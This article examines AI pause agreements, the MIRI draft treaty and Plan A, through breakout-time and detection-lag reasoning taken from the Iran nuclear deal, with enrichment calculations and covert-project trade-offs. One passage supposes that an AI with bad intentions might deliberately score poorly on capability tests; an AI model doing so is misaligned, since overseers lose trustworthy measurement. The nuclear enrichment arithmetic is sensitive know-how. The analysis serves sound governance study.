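# Breakout time and detection lag in agreements to pause AI development

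## What a pause agreement is and why timing decides whether it holds

A pause agreement is a commitment, usually between states, to halt or cap the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI). No such agreement exists. Supporters want time to solve the alignment problem (how to make very capable AI reliably do what people intend) and for governments to prepare. Their main fear is artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks. Some expect it to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods.

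Two proposals go into the most detail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, drafted a treaty that would halt dangerous development in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends slower development under joint American and Chinese monitoring, an approach called Plan A.

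Under either scheme a party has a motive to cheat, because the first to build much stronger AI might gain a permanent lead. If a cheater can finish before the others notice and stop it, the honest parties end up worse off than if they had never signed, and governments that foresee this will probably not sign. Whether a pause holds therefore depends heavily on how long it takes to build the AI, to detect the cheating and to stop it.

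### What goes into a model

A current AI model consists mostly of its weights, which are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that together determine how it responds. In training, computers process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the model's output. Developers usually produce a general model in pre-training, then refine it in post-training. Running the finished model, called inference, doesn't change the weights. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file and, with enough hardware of their own, run the model.

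A model's capability depends on compute, algorithms, data and the researchers who combine them. Compute, the processing power available for training and running models, comes from specialised chips. Analysts count these chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the speed of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that performs 990 trillion operations per second at the precision commonly used for AI. A site with 10,000 H100e can in theory perform about 10 billion billion operations per second. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

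Algorithms are the methods used to train AI models, and algorithmic progress means getting more capability from the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut that number about sevenfold by itself. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can do this kind of work.

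Compute and better algorithms can substitute for each other, which makes a pause hard to design. If an agreement capped compute but not research, and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a training run that needed 10,000 H100e would need only about 120 four years later. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, and eventually for ordinary consumer computers. If the agreement capped only research, developers could still apply more chips to known methods.

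The MIRI draft restricts training but leaves people free to run existing models, which is much less burdensome than banning AI outright. This works only as long as no existing model is dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues point out that once someone has trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe in use, or could do much of the work of AI development, an agreement must also control inference, which requires more invasive inspection. This is one of their main reasons for not delaying an agreement.

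### A halt: the MIRI draft

The draft treaty begins by banning the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can prove what a developer intends, any unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence.

Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powers could join later. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical agency that handles definitions and inspections. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, they would gain perhaps a couple of years. The coalition would therefore try to recruit as many countries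 as possible, and its members would deny non-members AI chips and the machines that make them.

The limits on training are based on total operations, with a ban above 10^24. Limiting capability directly was the preferred option, but no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Medium-sized runs need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and may use only methods from an approved list. Small runs are unrestricted.

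These limits mean little unless the parties know where the chips are. Every cluster above 16 H100e must be at a declared site, a data centre that its owner's government has reported to the other parties and opened to their monitoring. Governments have 120 days to find and register such clusters, must update the register at least every 90 days, and must give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of small clusters may have to move their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements at the sites help check for forbidden training. If these checks do not give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off.

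Monitors also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and the council may cap annual production so that no country builds up the capacity to break out suddenly. Research that advances frontier AI becomes illegal, and whistleblower programmes and interviews with researchers support the ban. Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting a project.

The restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift them only under conditions such as a years-long record of success in alignment research. They judged in November 2025 that the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that further advances in AI would weaken it. They also concede that, because the treaty allows existing chips to remain, a country that broke it might move quickly, whereas one that first had to rebuild the whole chip industry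 might need a decade or more. They accept the shorter time to keep the benefits of current AI, and rely on strong verification and political will to compensate.

### A slowdown: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, presents its plan as a year-by-year story. The project recommends the plan but does not predict that it will happen. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

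Plan A's first steps resemble MIRI's. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries declare their compute, and the whole world stops new training runs during negotiations. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes the monitoring in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres, known as whitesites, that each side's auditors can visit. The equipment for monitoring what the chips do would take a year or two to prepare.

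The proposals differ on what happens once training resumes. Plan A sets a capability ceiling, the most capable AI that the agreement allows, and both countries raise it at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human minds and use those AIs, under heavy guard, for alignment research. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) explains that the plan also prohibits rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers. In a software intelligence explosion, such systems improve AI software, the improved systems can improve it again, and progress may accelerate without any new chips.

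Companies must also open their research to one another and to outsiders. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* that this covers "everything but the model weights". The weights are excluded partly to guard against cheating, because a secret project that obtained them could use a strong enough model to do its research. In the scenario's default trajectory, AI goes from the level of top human experts to superintelligence in only two months.

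Plan A favours a rising ceiling over a long halt because, it argues, treaties are unlikely to last. It cites the START agreements on nuclear arms, which fell apart after about thirty years, and argues that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. A second concern is a secret AI programme run in violation of the agreement, though Plan A estimates that one using the 1.5% of chips that monitors might miss would need more than a decade. Scher and colleagues see the greater danger in haste. They think that using early, possibly misaligned AIs to solve alignment quickly might work but would be an irresponsible gamble. Plan A acknowledges that a reader who thinks the deal would be stable, and who expects little safety benefit from more capable AIs early on, should prefer the halt.

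Raising the ceiling shortens breakout time, however, because each step up leaves every party with less left to do to reach superintelligence if it cheats. Plan A also adds data centres, which would speed up a renewed race if the deal failed and the chips survived. To reduce that risk, it would put China's new centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival can reach them, on the theory that each owner would destroy its own machines before letting the other side capture them. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, thinks the build-out is a good idea only if verification and the destruction of the chips are both reliable and faster scaling brings large benefits.

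Diplomacy so far falls well short of either plan. In September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). At their Shenzhen summit in November, presidents Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*) and on keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The dialogue carries no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

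*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practice and advises against an arms-control-style deal. Such an exchange has no timing problem, since a party that ignores a hotline, for example, gains no decisive advantage. Timing becomes a problem when an agreement forbids something that would be very valuable to whoever got it first.

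### The argument in four premises

The case that an agreement can hold against a determined cheater rests on four premises:

1. The parties can identify the forbidden end point, the capability that nobody may reach.
2. Getting there from what the agreement allows takes at least some known length of time. This is the breakout time.
3. The other parties obtain convincing evidence of a violation within a known time of its start. This is the detection lag.
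4. They can then act, and the action stops the violation in the time that remains. The response time runs from the convincing evidence to the action that works.

If all four are true, a cheater gets caught and stopped short of the end point. In symbols the condition is short:

**breakout time > detection lag + response time**

What is left over is the margin:

**margin = breakout time − detection lag − response time**

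Suppose a secret project needs 24 months to reach the forbidden capability. The other parties have convincing evidence after 9 months and need 6 more to shut the project down. The violation ends in month 15, which leaves a margin of 9 months before the project would have reached the capability.

The comparison comes from nuclear diplomacy. Negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb. A positive margin probably helps mainly by deterring cheating, because a government that expects its project to be stopped before it finishes has little reason to begin. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about gathering chips at known sites, which are easier to watch and, in a crisis, to strike.

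The margin is sensitive to its inputs, as some invented cases show (all figures in months).

| Case | Breakout time | Detection lag | Response time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The secret project above | 24 | 9 | 6 | +9 |
| The same, with a further year of dispute over the evidence | 24 | 21 | 6 | −3 |
| The same, begun after a year of ordinary algorithmic progress | 8 | 9 | 6 | −7 |
| An open break at declared sites | 5 | 0 | 6 | −1 |

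The second row shows why the detection lag lasts until the evidence is convincing. An intelligence agency may suspect something in month 9, but nobody acts if other governments do not believe it. The third row applies the threefold yearly gain to a project that spends its whole breakout time computing. This is a simplification, but it shows why both proposals try to hold back algorithmic progress or the speed-up that automated research would bring. In the last row, a government expels the inspectors and uses all its declared chips at once. Everyone knows immediately, but the government still reaches the forbidden capability because that takes less time than the response. Reaching it at secret sites instead is called a sneak-out.

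The test must use the breakout time of the fastest plausible cheater, not a typical one, and the other two figures must allow for slow detection and a hesitant response. If 24 months is only an average and a lucky team could finish in 12, the margin in the first row becomes a shortfall of 3 months. The test also depends on the first premise, because breakout time can't be measured without an agreed end point. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so their draft forbids activities well short of it.

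Breakout time and detection lag also both depend on the size of the covert project. A project with many chips would be fast but easy to detect, and one with few chips would be slow but hard to detect, so the two quantities must be compared for a project of the same size. A cheater would pick the size that gave the smallest margin, and an agreement that passes the test for very large and very small projects may still fail for one of intermediate size.

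## Breakout time in the Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme and accept closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The deal is officially called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Its negotiators aimed for a breakout time of one year, in the narrow sense of the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

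"Enough for one bomb" conventionally means what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, calls a significant quantity. This is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains the chain reaction. That is about 28 kg of metal at 90% purity, according to *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* explains that negotiators measured the material instead of the finished weapon because it is the hardest part of a bomb to master and the easiest for outsiders to observe.

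### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Power reactors typically use fuel below 5%, and weapons use about 90%. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so plants have to separate them by their slight difference in weight. They turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), and spin it at high speed in centrifuges. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the middle richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links many of them into a cascade that passes the gas from one to the next.

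Engineers need a measure of effort that does not depend on the gas in the machine. The degree of enrichment won't do. A centrifuge that spins a single pure isotope enriches nothing, although it runs exactly as it would with a mixture, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* points out. The physicist Paul Dirac solved this in 1941 by giving a gas a value that depends on its composition. The work that a machine does is the value it adds, which engineers count in separative work units. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, gives the standard formula:

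**separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)**

**V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))**

P is the mass of the product, W the mass of the waste, or tails, and F the mass of the feed, all in kilograms. The lowercase letters p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. No uranium is lost, so F = P + W. The amount of uranium-235 also stays the same, and combining the two balances gives F = P × (p − w) ÷ (f − w).

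To produce 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium at 0.711%, leaving 0.3% in the tails, Iran must feed in about 6,111 kg and discard 6,083 kg. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The separative work is 28 × 1.758 + 6,083 × 5.771 − 6,111 × 4.869, or about 5,400 units, which is 193 for each kilogram of product.

Published figures are close to this. In *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (Washington Institute, 2015), Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated that one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, assuming 27 kg of enriched uranium. Iran Watch, a project that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, estimates about 195 units per kilogram.

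### The calculation behind the year

Before the deal, Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges installed and nearly 12 tons of low-enriched uranium. For ten years, the deal limited it to enriching uranium in 5,060 centrifuges, all of them IR-1s, its oldest model. For 15 years, Iran could hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (UF6) enriched to 3.67%, could not enrich beyond that level, and could enrich only at Natanz.

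A cheater could start with the permitted stock, which is already partly enriched. Fluorine makes up about a third of the weight of UF6, so 300 kg of the gas holds about 203 kg of uranium. Enriching each kilogram to 3.67% took about 4.7 units of work, or roughly 940 units in all. That leaves about 4,460 of the 5,400 units still to do.

Heinonen estimates that an IR-1 centrifuge performs between 0.75 and 1 separative work units a year. At 0.9 units each, 5,060 machines perform about 4,550 units a year and would finish the enrichment in 11.7 months, close to the official estimate of about a year.

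The estimate depends on the assumed output of each machine. At 1 unit per machine per year, the breakout time falls to about ten and a half months, and at 0.75 it rises to 14 months. The IR-1 also performed far below its potential. Glaser calculated that a machine of this type could reach about 2.5 units a year, and at that rate the permitted centrifuges would have needed only a little over four months. The one-year breakout time therefore depended partly on Iran's centrifuges continuing to perform poorly. The negotiators recognized this, and the deal provided for the IAEA to measure performance so that any significant improvement would count against the cap.

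Other simplifications made the estimate too short. Iran's cascades were set up to make reactor fuel, and reconfiguring them would have taken time. *Uranium* notes that Iran had also never made weapons-grade uranium and could not count on succeeding at the first attempt. On the other hand, Iran was allowed to store its surplus centrifuges at Natanz under IAEA monitoring instead of destroying them, and it could have started to reinstall them after expelling the inspectors.

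*Coming Up Short*, a 2026 post on the newsletter Strategic Simplicity, accounts for both of these effects in a deliberately crude model. Iran starts with 5,000 units a year of capacity and 300 kg at 3.67%, and adds two cascades of 170 centrifuges every month. It takes seven months to accumulate about 1,000 kg at 3.67%, then just under two more months to enrich this to 90%. Time to rearrange the cascades brings the total closer to a year. The two calculations make different simplifications and still roughly agree, so a year was probably a fair central estimate, though it was less convincing as a guaranteed minimum. Some non-government experts thought that Iran could cut it by a few months or more by combining better machines, better cascades, extra stock and reinstalled centrifuges.

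### Why uranium at 20% is most of the way to a bomb

The stock matters so much because the early stages of enrichment take most of the work. The table applies the same formula to one significant quantity, with 0.3% tails throughout. The last column shows how long the deal's 5,060 centrifuges would need to finish the enrichment, not counting any time to rearrange them.

| Starting material | Uranium needed (kg) | Work already done | Work left (units) | Time left |
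|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7% | 6,110 | 0% | 5,400 | 14 months |
| 3.67% | 745 | 64% | 1,930 | 5 months |
| 20% | 127 | 90% | 520 | 6 weeks |
| 60% | 42 | 98% | 130 | 10 days |

Enriching uranium mainly means removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of it for every atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 3.67% has 26, and uranium enriched to 20% has four. Reaching 90% means removing most of those last four, from a much smaller amount of gas. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) gives the same figure, about 90%, for the share of the enrichment work already done when material reaches the 20% level.

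Making low-enriched uranium does part of the work of producing weapons-grade uranium, so a cap on centrifuges alone would achieve little if Iran could build up a large stock of it. The deal allowed Iran 300 kg, well under a third of the amount needed for one bomb. Each additional 100 kg of low-enriched uranium gas would have shortened breakout by about three and a half weeks.

This made slow violations tempting. Heinonen called the tactic a "creep-out" and noted that Iran's stock of low-enriched gas had stayed above the agreed level under the interim agreement of 2013. In an essay written during the talks in early 2015, the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, pointed out that a limit on stock holds only as long as Iran keeps shipping out or converting new material. Iran could let the stock grow and blame a fault at a conversion plant, but it would have to install machines to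 exceed a limit on centrifuges. The stock limit did lengthen breakout time, but it needed closer monitoring than a centrifuge limit.

### Why the negotiators chose a year

During the talks John Kerry, the US secretary of state, promised to extend breakout time from about two months to at least a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (April 2026) quotes Jon Wolfsthal, an official on President Obama's National Security Council, as saying that the purpose was to leave enough time for an international response. Heinonen treated breakout time as the sum of detection time and action time, which is the condition for a successful agreement when the margin is zero. He doubted that a year was generous, because disputes over evidence could use up several months.

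However, the twelve-month figure does not come from physics. The Bipartisan Policy Center inferred that the United States could tolerate a breakout time of two or three months, since the interim agreement had kept Iran's at about that length. It judged that breakout time would become dangerous at around four weeks, because the deal's procedure for resolving disputes took 30 days.

In an essay, the Foreign Policy Research Institute argued that a breakout time of a few weeks is enough if the response is an air strike. A year helps only if diplomacy could persuade a government to stop partway through building a bomb, which the institute thought unlikely for Iran. It suggested that a shorter breakout time might deter Iran better, because Iran would know that the only possible response was military. The Arms Control Association, however, argued that an attack would only delay the programme and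 might convince Iran that it needed a bomb. The breakout time a deal needs therefore depends on which response the other parties are prepared to use, and the parties to this deal preferred one that took months.

The choice of a one-year breakout time was also partly political. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the breakout figure was "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically". Gary Samore, who had coordinated arms control policy in the Obama White House, said that the administration needed a figure that long to win over Congress and US allies.

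### How the limits were to lapse

The deal took effect in January 2016, and its physical limits were due to end in stages. After year 8, Iran could build up to 200 each of two advanced centrifuges, the IR-6 and IR-8, every year, at first without their rotors. The cap of 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges would end after year 10, when Iran could begin replacing them under a plan it had filed with the IAEA. The limits on stockpile, enrichment level and location would end after year 15. Some inspections were to continue indefinitely.

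Obama conceded that by "year 13, 14, 15" breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero". The Bipartisan Policy Center calculated that breakout time would fall to about ten weeks from year 13 and to less than three weeks in year 16. It thought Obama was a little pessimistic about the date, because the limit on Iran's enriched uranium stockpile would apply until year 15.

In its analysis, the two limits worked together. With 300 kg of low-enriched gas, a four-week breakout would take the equivalent of about 65,000 IR-1s. The formula above gives the same result, since 65,000 machines at 0.9 units a year each would perform the remaining 4,460 units in four weeks. Iranian officials described the IR-8 as 17 times as fast as the IR-1, and common estimates made the IR-6 about five times as fast, so a year's permitted production of the two models would equal about 4,400 IR-1s. At that rate,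 Iran would not have had enough machines until year 22. With 1,800 kg of gas, about 30,000 IR-1 equivalents would be enough, and Iran could have had both the gas and the machines by the end of year 16.

*Uranium* records a disagreement among its contributors about breakout time at year 15. Some expected two to three months, about the same as before the deal, while others thought a few weeks possible if Iran perfected its newest centrifuges. Iran's centrifuge replacement plan was not public, and nobody knew how well the IR-6 and IR-8 would work.

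Supporters could reply that without a deal Iran might have reached the same point much sooner. That seems right, but it means the deal's benefit was a delay of ten to fifteen years. Its limits gave no protection after that, unless the parties negotiated new ones or Iran no longer wanted the option of a bomb.

### From twelve months to less than a week

The deal broke down before its limits expired. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. In January 2019 US intelligence still put breakout time at about a year, but Iran began to exceed the limits that spring and summer. By June 2020 it was enriching to 4.5% and held 1,088 kg of low-enriched uranium, more than enough for one bomb if enriched further. The Arms Control Association reports that estimates of breakout time then ranged from three to six months. They varied mainly because outsiders lacked a long record of how Iran's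 advanced centrifuges performed.

Breakout time fell sharply once Iran began enriching uranium to 20% and then 60%. In March 2022, a State Department official put it at as little as one week. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in 2023 that it had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days, KEYT reported. In May 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency judged it to be "probably less than one week". Just before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran could have made enough material for one bomb within days and for up to ten within weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*.

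Much of this can no longer be reversed, because Iran has learned to build and run better centrifuges. State Department officials said that even a full return to the 2015 limits would have given a breakout time of less than a year. *Coming Up Short* estimates that those limits would give four to five months today. It assumes that Iran can install six cascades a month, as it did in 2025, with machines that each do about 6 units a year. Even a deal that left Iran with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium would give perhaps six or seven months.

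The post notes a large uncertainty about Iran's centrifuge supply, because Iran may have drawn on stored machines in 2025. If bombing destroyed the remaining stock along with the factories, Iran would get new centrifuges more slowly. A negotiator would need good knowledge of that stock to rely on this delay, but the IAEA lost most of its ability to monitor centrifuge production in 2021.

In late 2026 nobody outside Iran can calculate its breakout time with any confidence. The calculation requires a count of working centrifuges and a measurement of the enriched uranium stock, which inspectors normally supply. They left after the strikes of June 2025, and more US and Israeli strikes began in February 2026. The October edition of the Congressional Research Service's paper describes the deal as effectively no longer in force. It gives the IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock as 440.9 kg enriched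 to up to 60% and 184.1 kg enriched to up to 20%. Based on the table above, the 60% material alone would be enough for about ten bombs after a little more enrichment. Iran's foreign minister said in March that the uranium lay under rubble and that there was no plan to recover it. US and Iranian officials say that enrichment has not resumed.

The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026 for breaching its obligations, the first such step in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). There is no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in monitoring to move towards a bomb (Stephen N R, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*,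 2026). But the IAEA can't establish where Iran's enriched uranium is or whether Iran has enriched it further.

### What the measure leaves out

Besides enriching enough uranium for a bomb, Iran would have to turn the uranium gas into metal, shape it into a core, surround the core with explosives that compress it evenly, and fit the result on a missile. In 2015 US intelligence thought these other steps would take about a year and could run in parallel with enrichment. Before the deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iran needed two to three months to enrich the uranium and about a year for a weapon. Under the deal it needed about a year to enrich the uranium and, if the work did run in parallel, still about a year for a weapon. On those estimates, the deal hardly changed the total time to a first bomb.

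The deal lengthened uranium enrichment, the stage that outsiders could see. Laboratories can do much of the weapon work in secret, while enrichment at a declared plant needs rows of centrifuges under inspectors' cameras. If Iran had already prepared the other components, uranium production would have been the last clear signal. That is a good reason to watch the uranium, but it does not justify speaking as if Iran were a week from a bomb.

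Breakout time and the time needed to build a bomb can differ widely. Before the June 2025 strikes, when breakout time was a matter of days, US intelligence thought Iran would need three to six months to produce the uranium and build a bomb. By May 2026 the estimate was about a year, according to a Reuters report summarised by Middle East Eye (2026). In February 2026, however, the US envoy Steve Witkoff warned that Iran was about a week from having enough material for a bomb (The Washington Times, 2026). The Arms Control Association had cautioned in 2020 that people confuse the two measures, and that a short breakout time can then be used to argue for military action.

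A second problem with the breakout estimate is that it assumes a single bomb. A country that has never tested a weapon would take a great risk by relying on just one, and if it tested that one, it would have nothing left to deter an attack. Two bombs would have taken about 26 months under the deal's limits, because the permitted uranium stockpile would have sped up only the first. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* therefore calls a dash for one weapon highly improbable and argues that realistic plans would leave more time for detection.

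The standard breakout estimate can also be too long, because a significant quantity is a convention and a competent designer may need less. Iran Watch assumes 16 kg of metal in the core, based on a black-market design that Iran had access to, and allows for 20 kg of enriched material per weapon. This reduces the work to about 3,900 units and the deal's one-year breakout time to about eight months. Some experts think that as little as 7 kg might be enough for a smaller explosion. The standard figure therefore isn't clearly a worst case for a cheater's first weapon. The Arms Control Association responds that a beginner would probably waste material and need the full amount or more.

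Breakout time also measures a country's capability and gives little evidence of its intentions. Between 2019 and 2025 Iran's breakout time fell from a year to less than a week, but US intelligence still judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. Critics conclude that a deal should also address Iran's motives, through sanctions relief and regional diplomacy. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told Congress in 2012 that Iran weighed benefits and drawbacks when making nuclear decisions, which suggests that outsiders could influence those decisions.

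This argument has force, and the years of near-zero breakout time are the best evidence for it. But intentions are hard to verify and can change within weeks, while dismantling a centrifuge hall has lasting effects. A longer breakout time is probably best understood as insurance against Iran changing its mind. People who expect Iran never to want a bomb will think the deal gave up too much for this protection, and those who expect it to want one eventually will object that the protection ended after fifteen years.

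### Breakout and sneak-out

The most serious objection to the one-year estimate, the best-known number in the debate, is that it assumed Iran would use its declared plants. The US government long judged that Iran would more probably use secret ones. Inspectors would quickly notice an attempt at a declared plant such as Natanz, and bombers could reach it.

The declared limits still mattered for a secret plant, because it would not have to repeat enrichment work already done on the uranium. Heinonen raised the scenario that Iran could make low-enriched uranium gas openly and divert it to a small hidden site for the final stage. After the 2025 strikes, Iran Watch estimated how long hidden plants of several sizes would take to make the uranium for five weapons, assuming a mixture of advanced centrifuges was already installed and ready to run.

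| Starting material | 1,044 centrifuges | 1,566 centrifuges | 3,132 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 45 days | 29 days | 15 days |
| Up to 5% | 473 days | 305 days | 153 days |
| Natural uranium | 1,535 days | 992 days | 496 days |

The smallest plant, which would cover about two and a half basketball courts, would need six weeks starting from uranium enriched to 60%. Starting from natural uranium, it would need more than four years and a supply of uranium gas from another secret facility. A limit on the declared stock therefore makes a sneak-out much slower, provided the limit is in force and Iran has no undeclared stock, but it does not shorten the time before anyone notices the plant.

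As with a covert AI project, a larger plant is faster but easier to detect. The largest plant in the table finishes three times as fast as the smallest but takes up about twice the area of an ice hockey rink. Better centrifuges ease this trade-off because fewer of them can do the same work in a smaller building. That is why critics in 2015 objected to the research on advanced centrifuges that the deal allowed and worried about how many centrifuges Iran already had in undeclared storage.

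The deal's defenders relied on inspections, not the one-year figure, to cover secret plants. These inspections included monitoring of centrifuge production and rights of access to undeclared sites. The United States and the IAEA said they were confident that they would detect an attempt at either a declared or a secret site. Heinonen was less confident, and pointed to past programmes that went unnoticed for years. Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant, was secret until 2009.

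## What would count as breakout in AI

The negotiators of the Iran deal disagreed about how quickly Iran could produce a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium, but they agreed that this was what they wanted to prevent. A pause agreement needs a similar threshold before anyone can estimate how long a cheater would take to reach it. Writers on AI risk use four main candidates: the full automation of AI research, superintelligence, a decisive strategic advantage over rivals, and the ability to help cause mass casualties. Today's models are probably much closer to some of these than to others, so a covert project could be months from one and years from another.

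### Full automation of AI research

Once AI does all the research, the supply of skilled people no longer limits progress. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research, because such systems might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

Research takes many skills, so it is hard to say when AI has automated all of it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will reach various milestones, singles out the full automation of coding. A company could test for that fairly directly by asking whether it would rather lose its human software engineers or its coding AI. AI's judgment about which experiments are worth running is harder to test, since it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. Automation is also gradual. AI already writes much of the code at large technology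 companies, and there may be no particular day when people are no longer needed. The company would see its own research speed up, but a foreign inspector would have to infer this from indirect signs, such as a few people running a very large number of experiments.

For a state that wants a lasting lead, this end point comes early, so it gives a short breakout time. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasters who in 2025 gave median dates between 2028 and 2033. That is roughly one to seven years from December 2026 for companies that work openly with all the chips they can buy. A covert project with fewer chips would probably need longer, but the low end leaves little time for an agreement that lets everyone keep today's best models.

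### Superintelligence

The MIRI draft and Plan A are both meant to postpone superintelligence, but a cheater who started from Plan A's final ceiling would be only one step away from it. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast episode about the plan, call that ceiling "top-expert-dominating AI", which works like human experts but faster and more cheaply.

The definitions differ in ways that could matter in a dispute. The MIRI researchers mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, while the AI Futures Project means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all of them. The MIRI treaty uses a third test, the ability to destroy humanity. A system could pass that test but still perform worse than people at some unusual task, and so fail to meet the MIRI researchers' definition.

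Nobody can safely run the treaty's test. Weaker tests of knowledge or planning give only indirect evidence, and a system with bad intentions might deliberately score poorly on them.

Measuring breakout time to superintelligence instead of to automated research adds however long the automated researchers would need to get from one to the other. If that takes three years, the other parties gain three more years to notice and act, but if it takes two months, as in Plan A's default trajectory, the choice of end point hardly matters. People who expect this step to be slow can therefore accept a higher capability ceiling, while those who expect it to be fast have good reason to treat automated research as the end point.

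### A decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition, which is advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, people who favour racing seldom use the phrase, but some have something similar in mind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of "robust military superiority". Of the possible definitions of breakout, a decisive strategic advantage comes closest to explaining why a government would cheat.

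AI could give a state a decisive advantage by undermining a particular weapon, possibly without being superintelligent. An OpenAI paper on international security describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040, navies would then face sensors they had not expected until long after the period their current plans cover. Nuclear powers hide missiles on submarines so that no first strike can destroy them all, and a state that could find the submarines might no longer fear retaliation.

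The advantage could also be economic. Forethought models an economy whose growth rate rises with its size, because AI lets a country turn output into more labour, which makes more output. With Y₀ as the starting output, t as time and k as a constant, output is:

**Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)**

In this model, small leads become large ones. An economy that starts twice as big as another is three times as big once it has doubled, and eleven times as big once it has grown tenfold. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would stay at two.

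Forethought doubts that real countries would separate so cleanly. Other countries can trade with each other, so a country would need more than half of world output to pull away from all of them. The United States has about a quarter, though a rise in its share comparable to Britain's in the industrial revolution would take it to around 70%. Forethought also finds fairly convincing the objection that rivals can copy the leader's technology. It concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its inventions from spreading.

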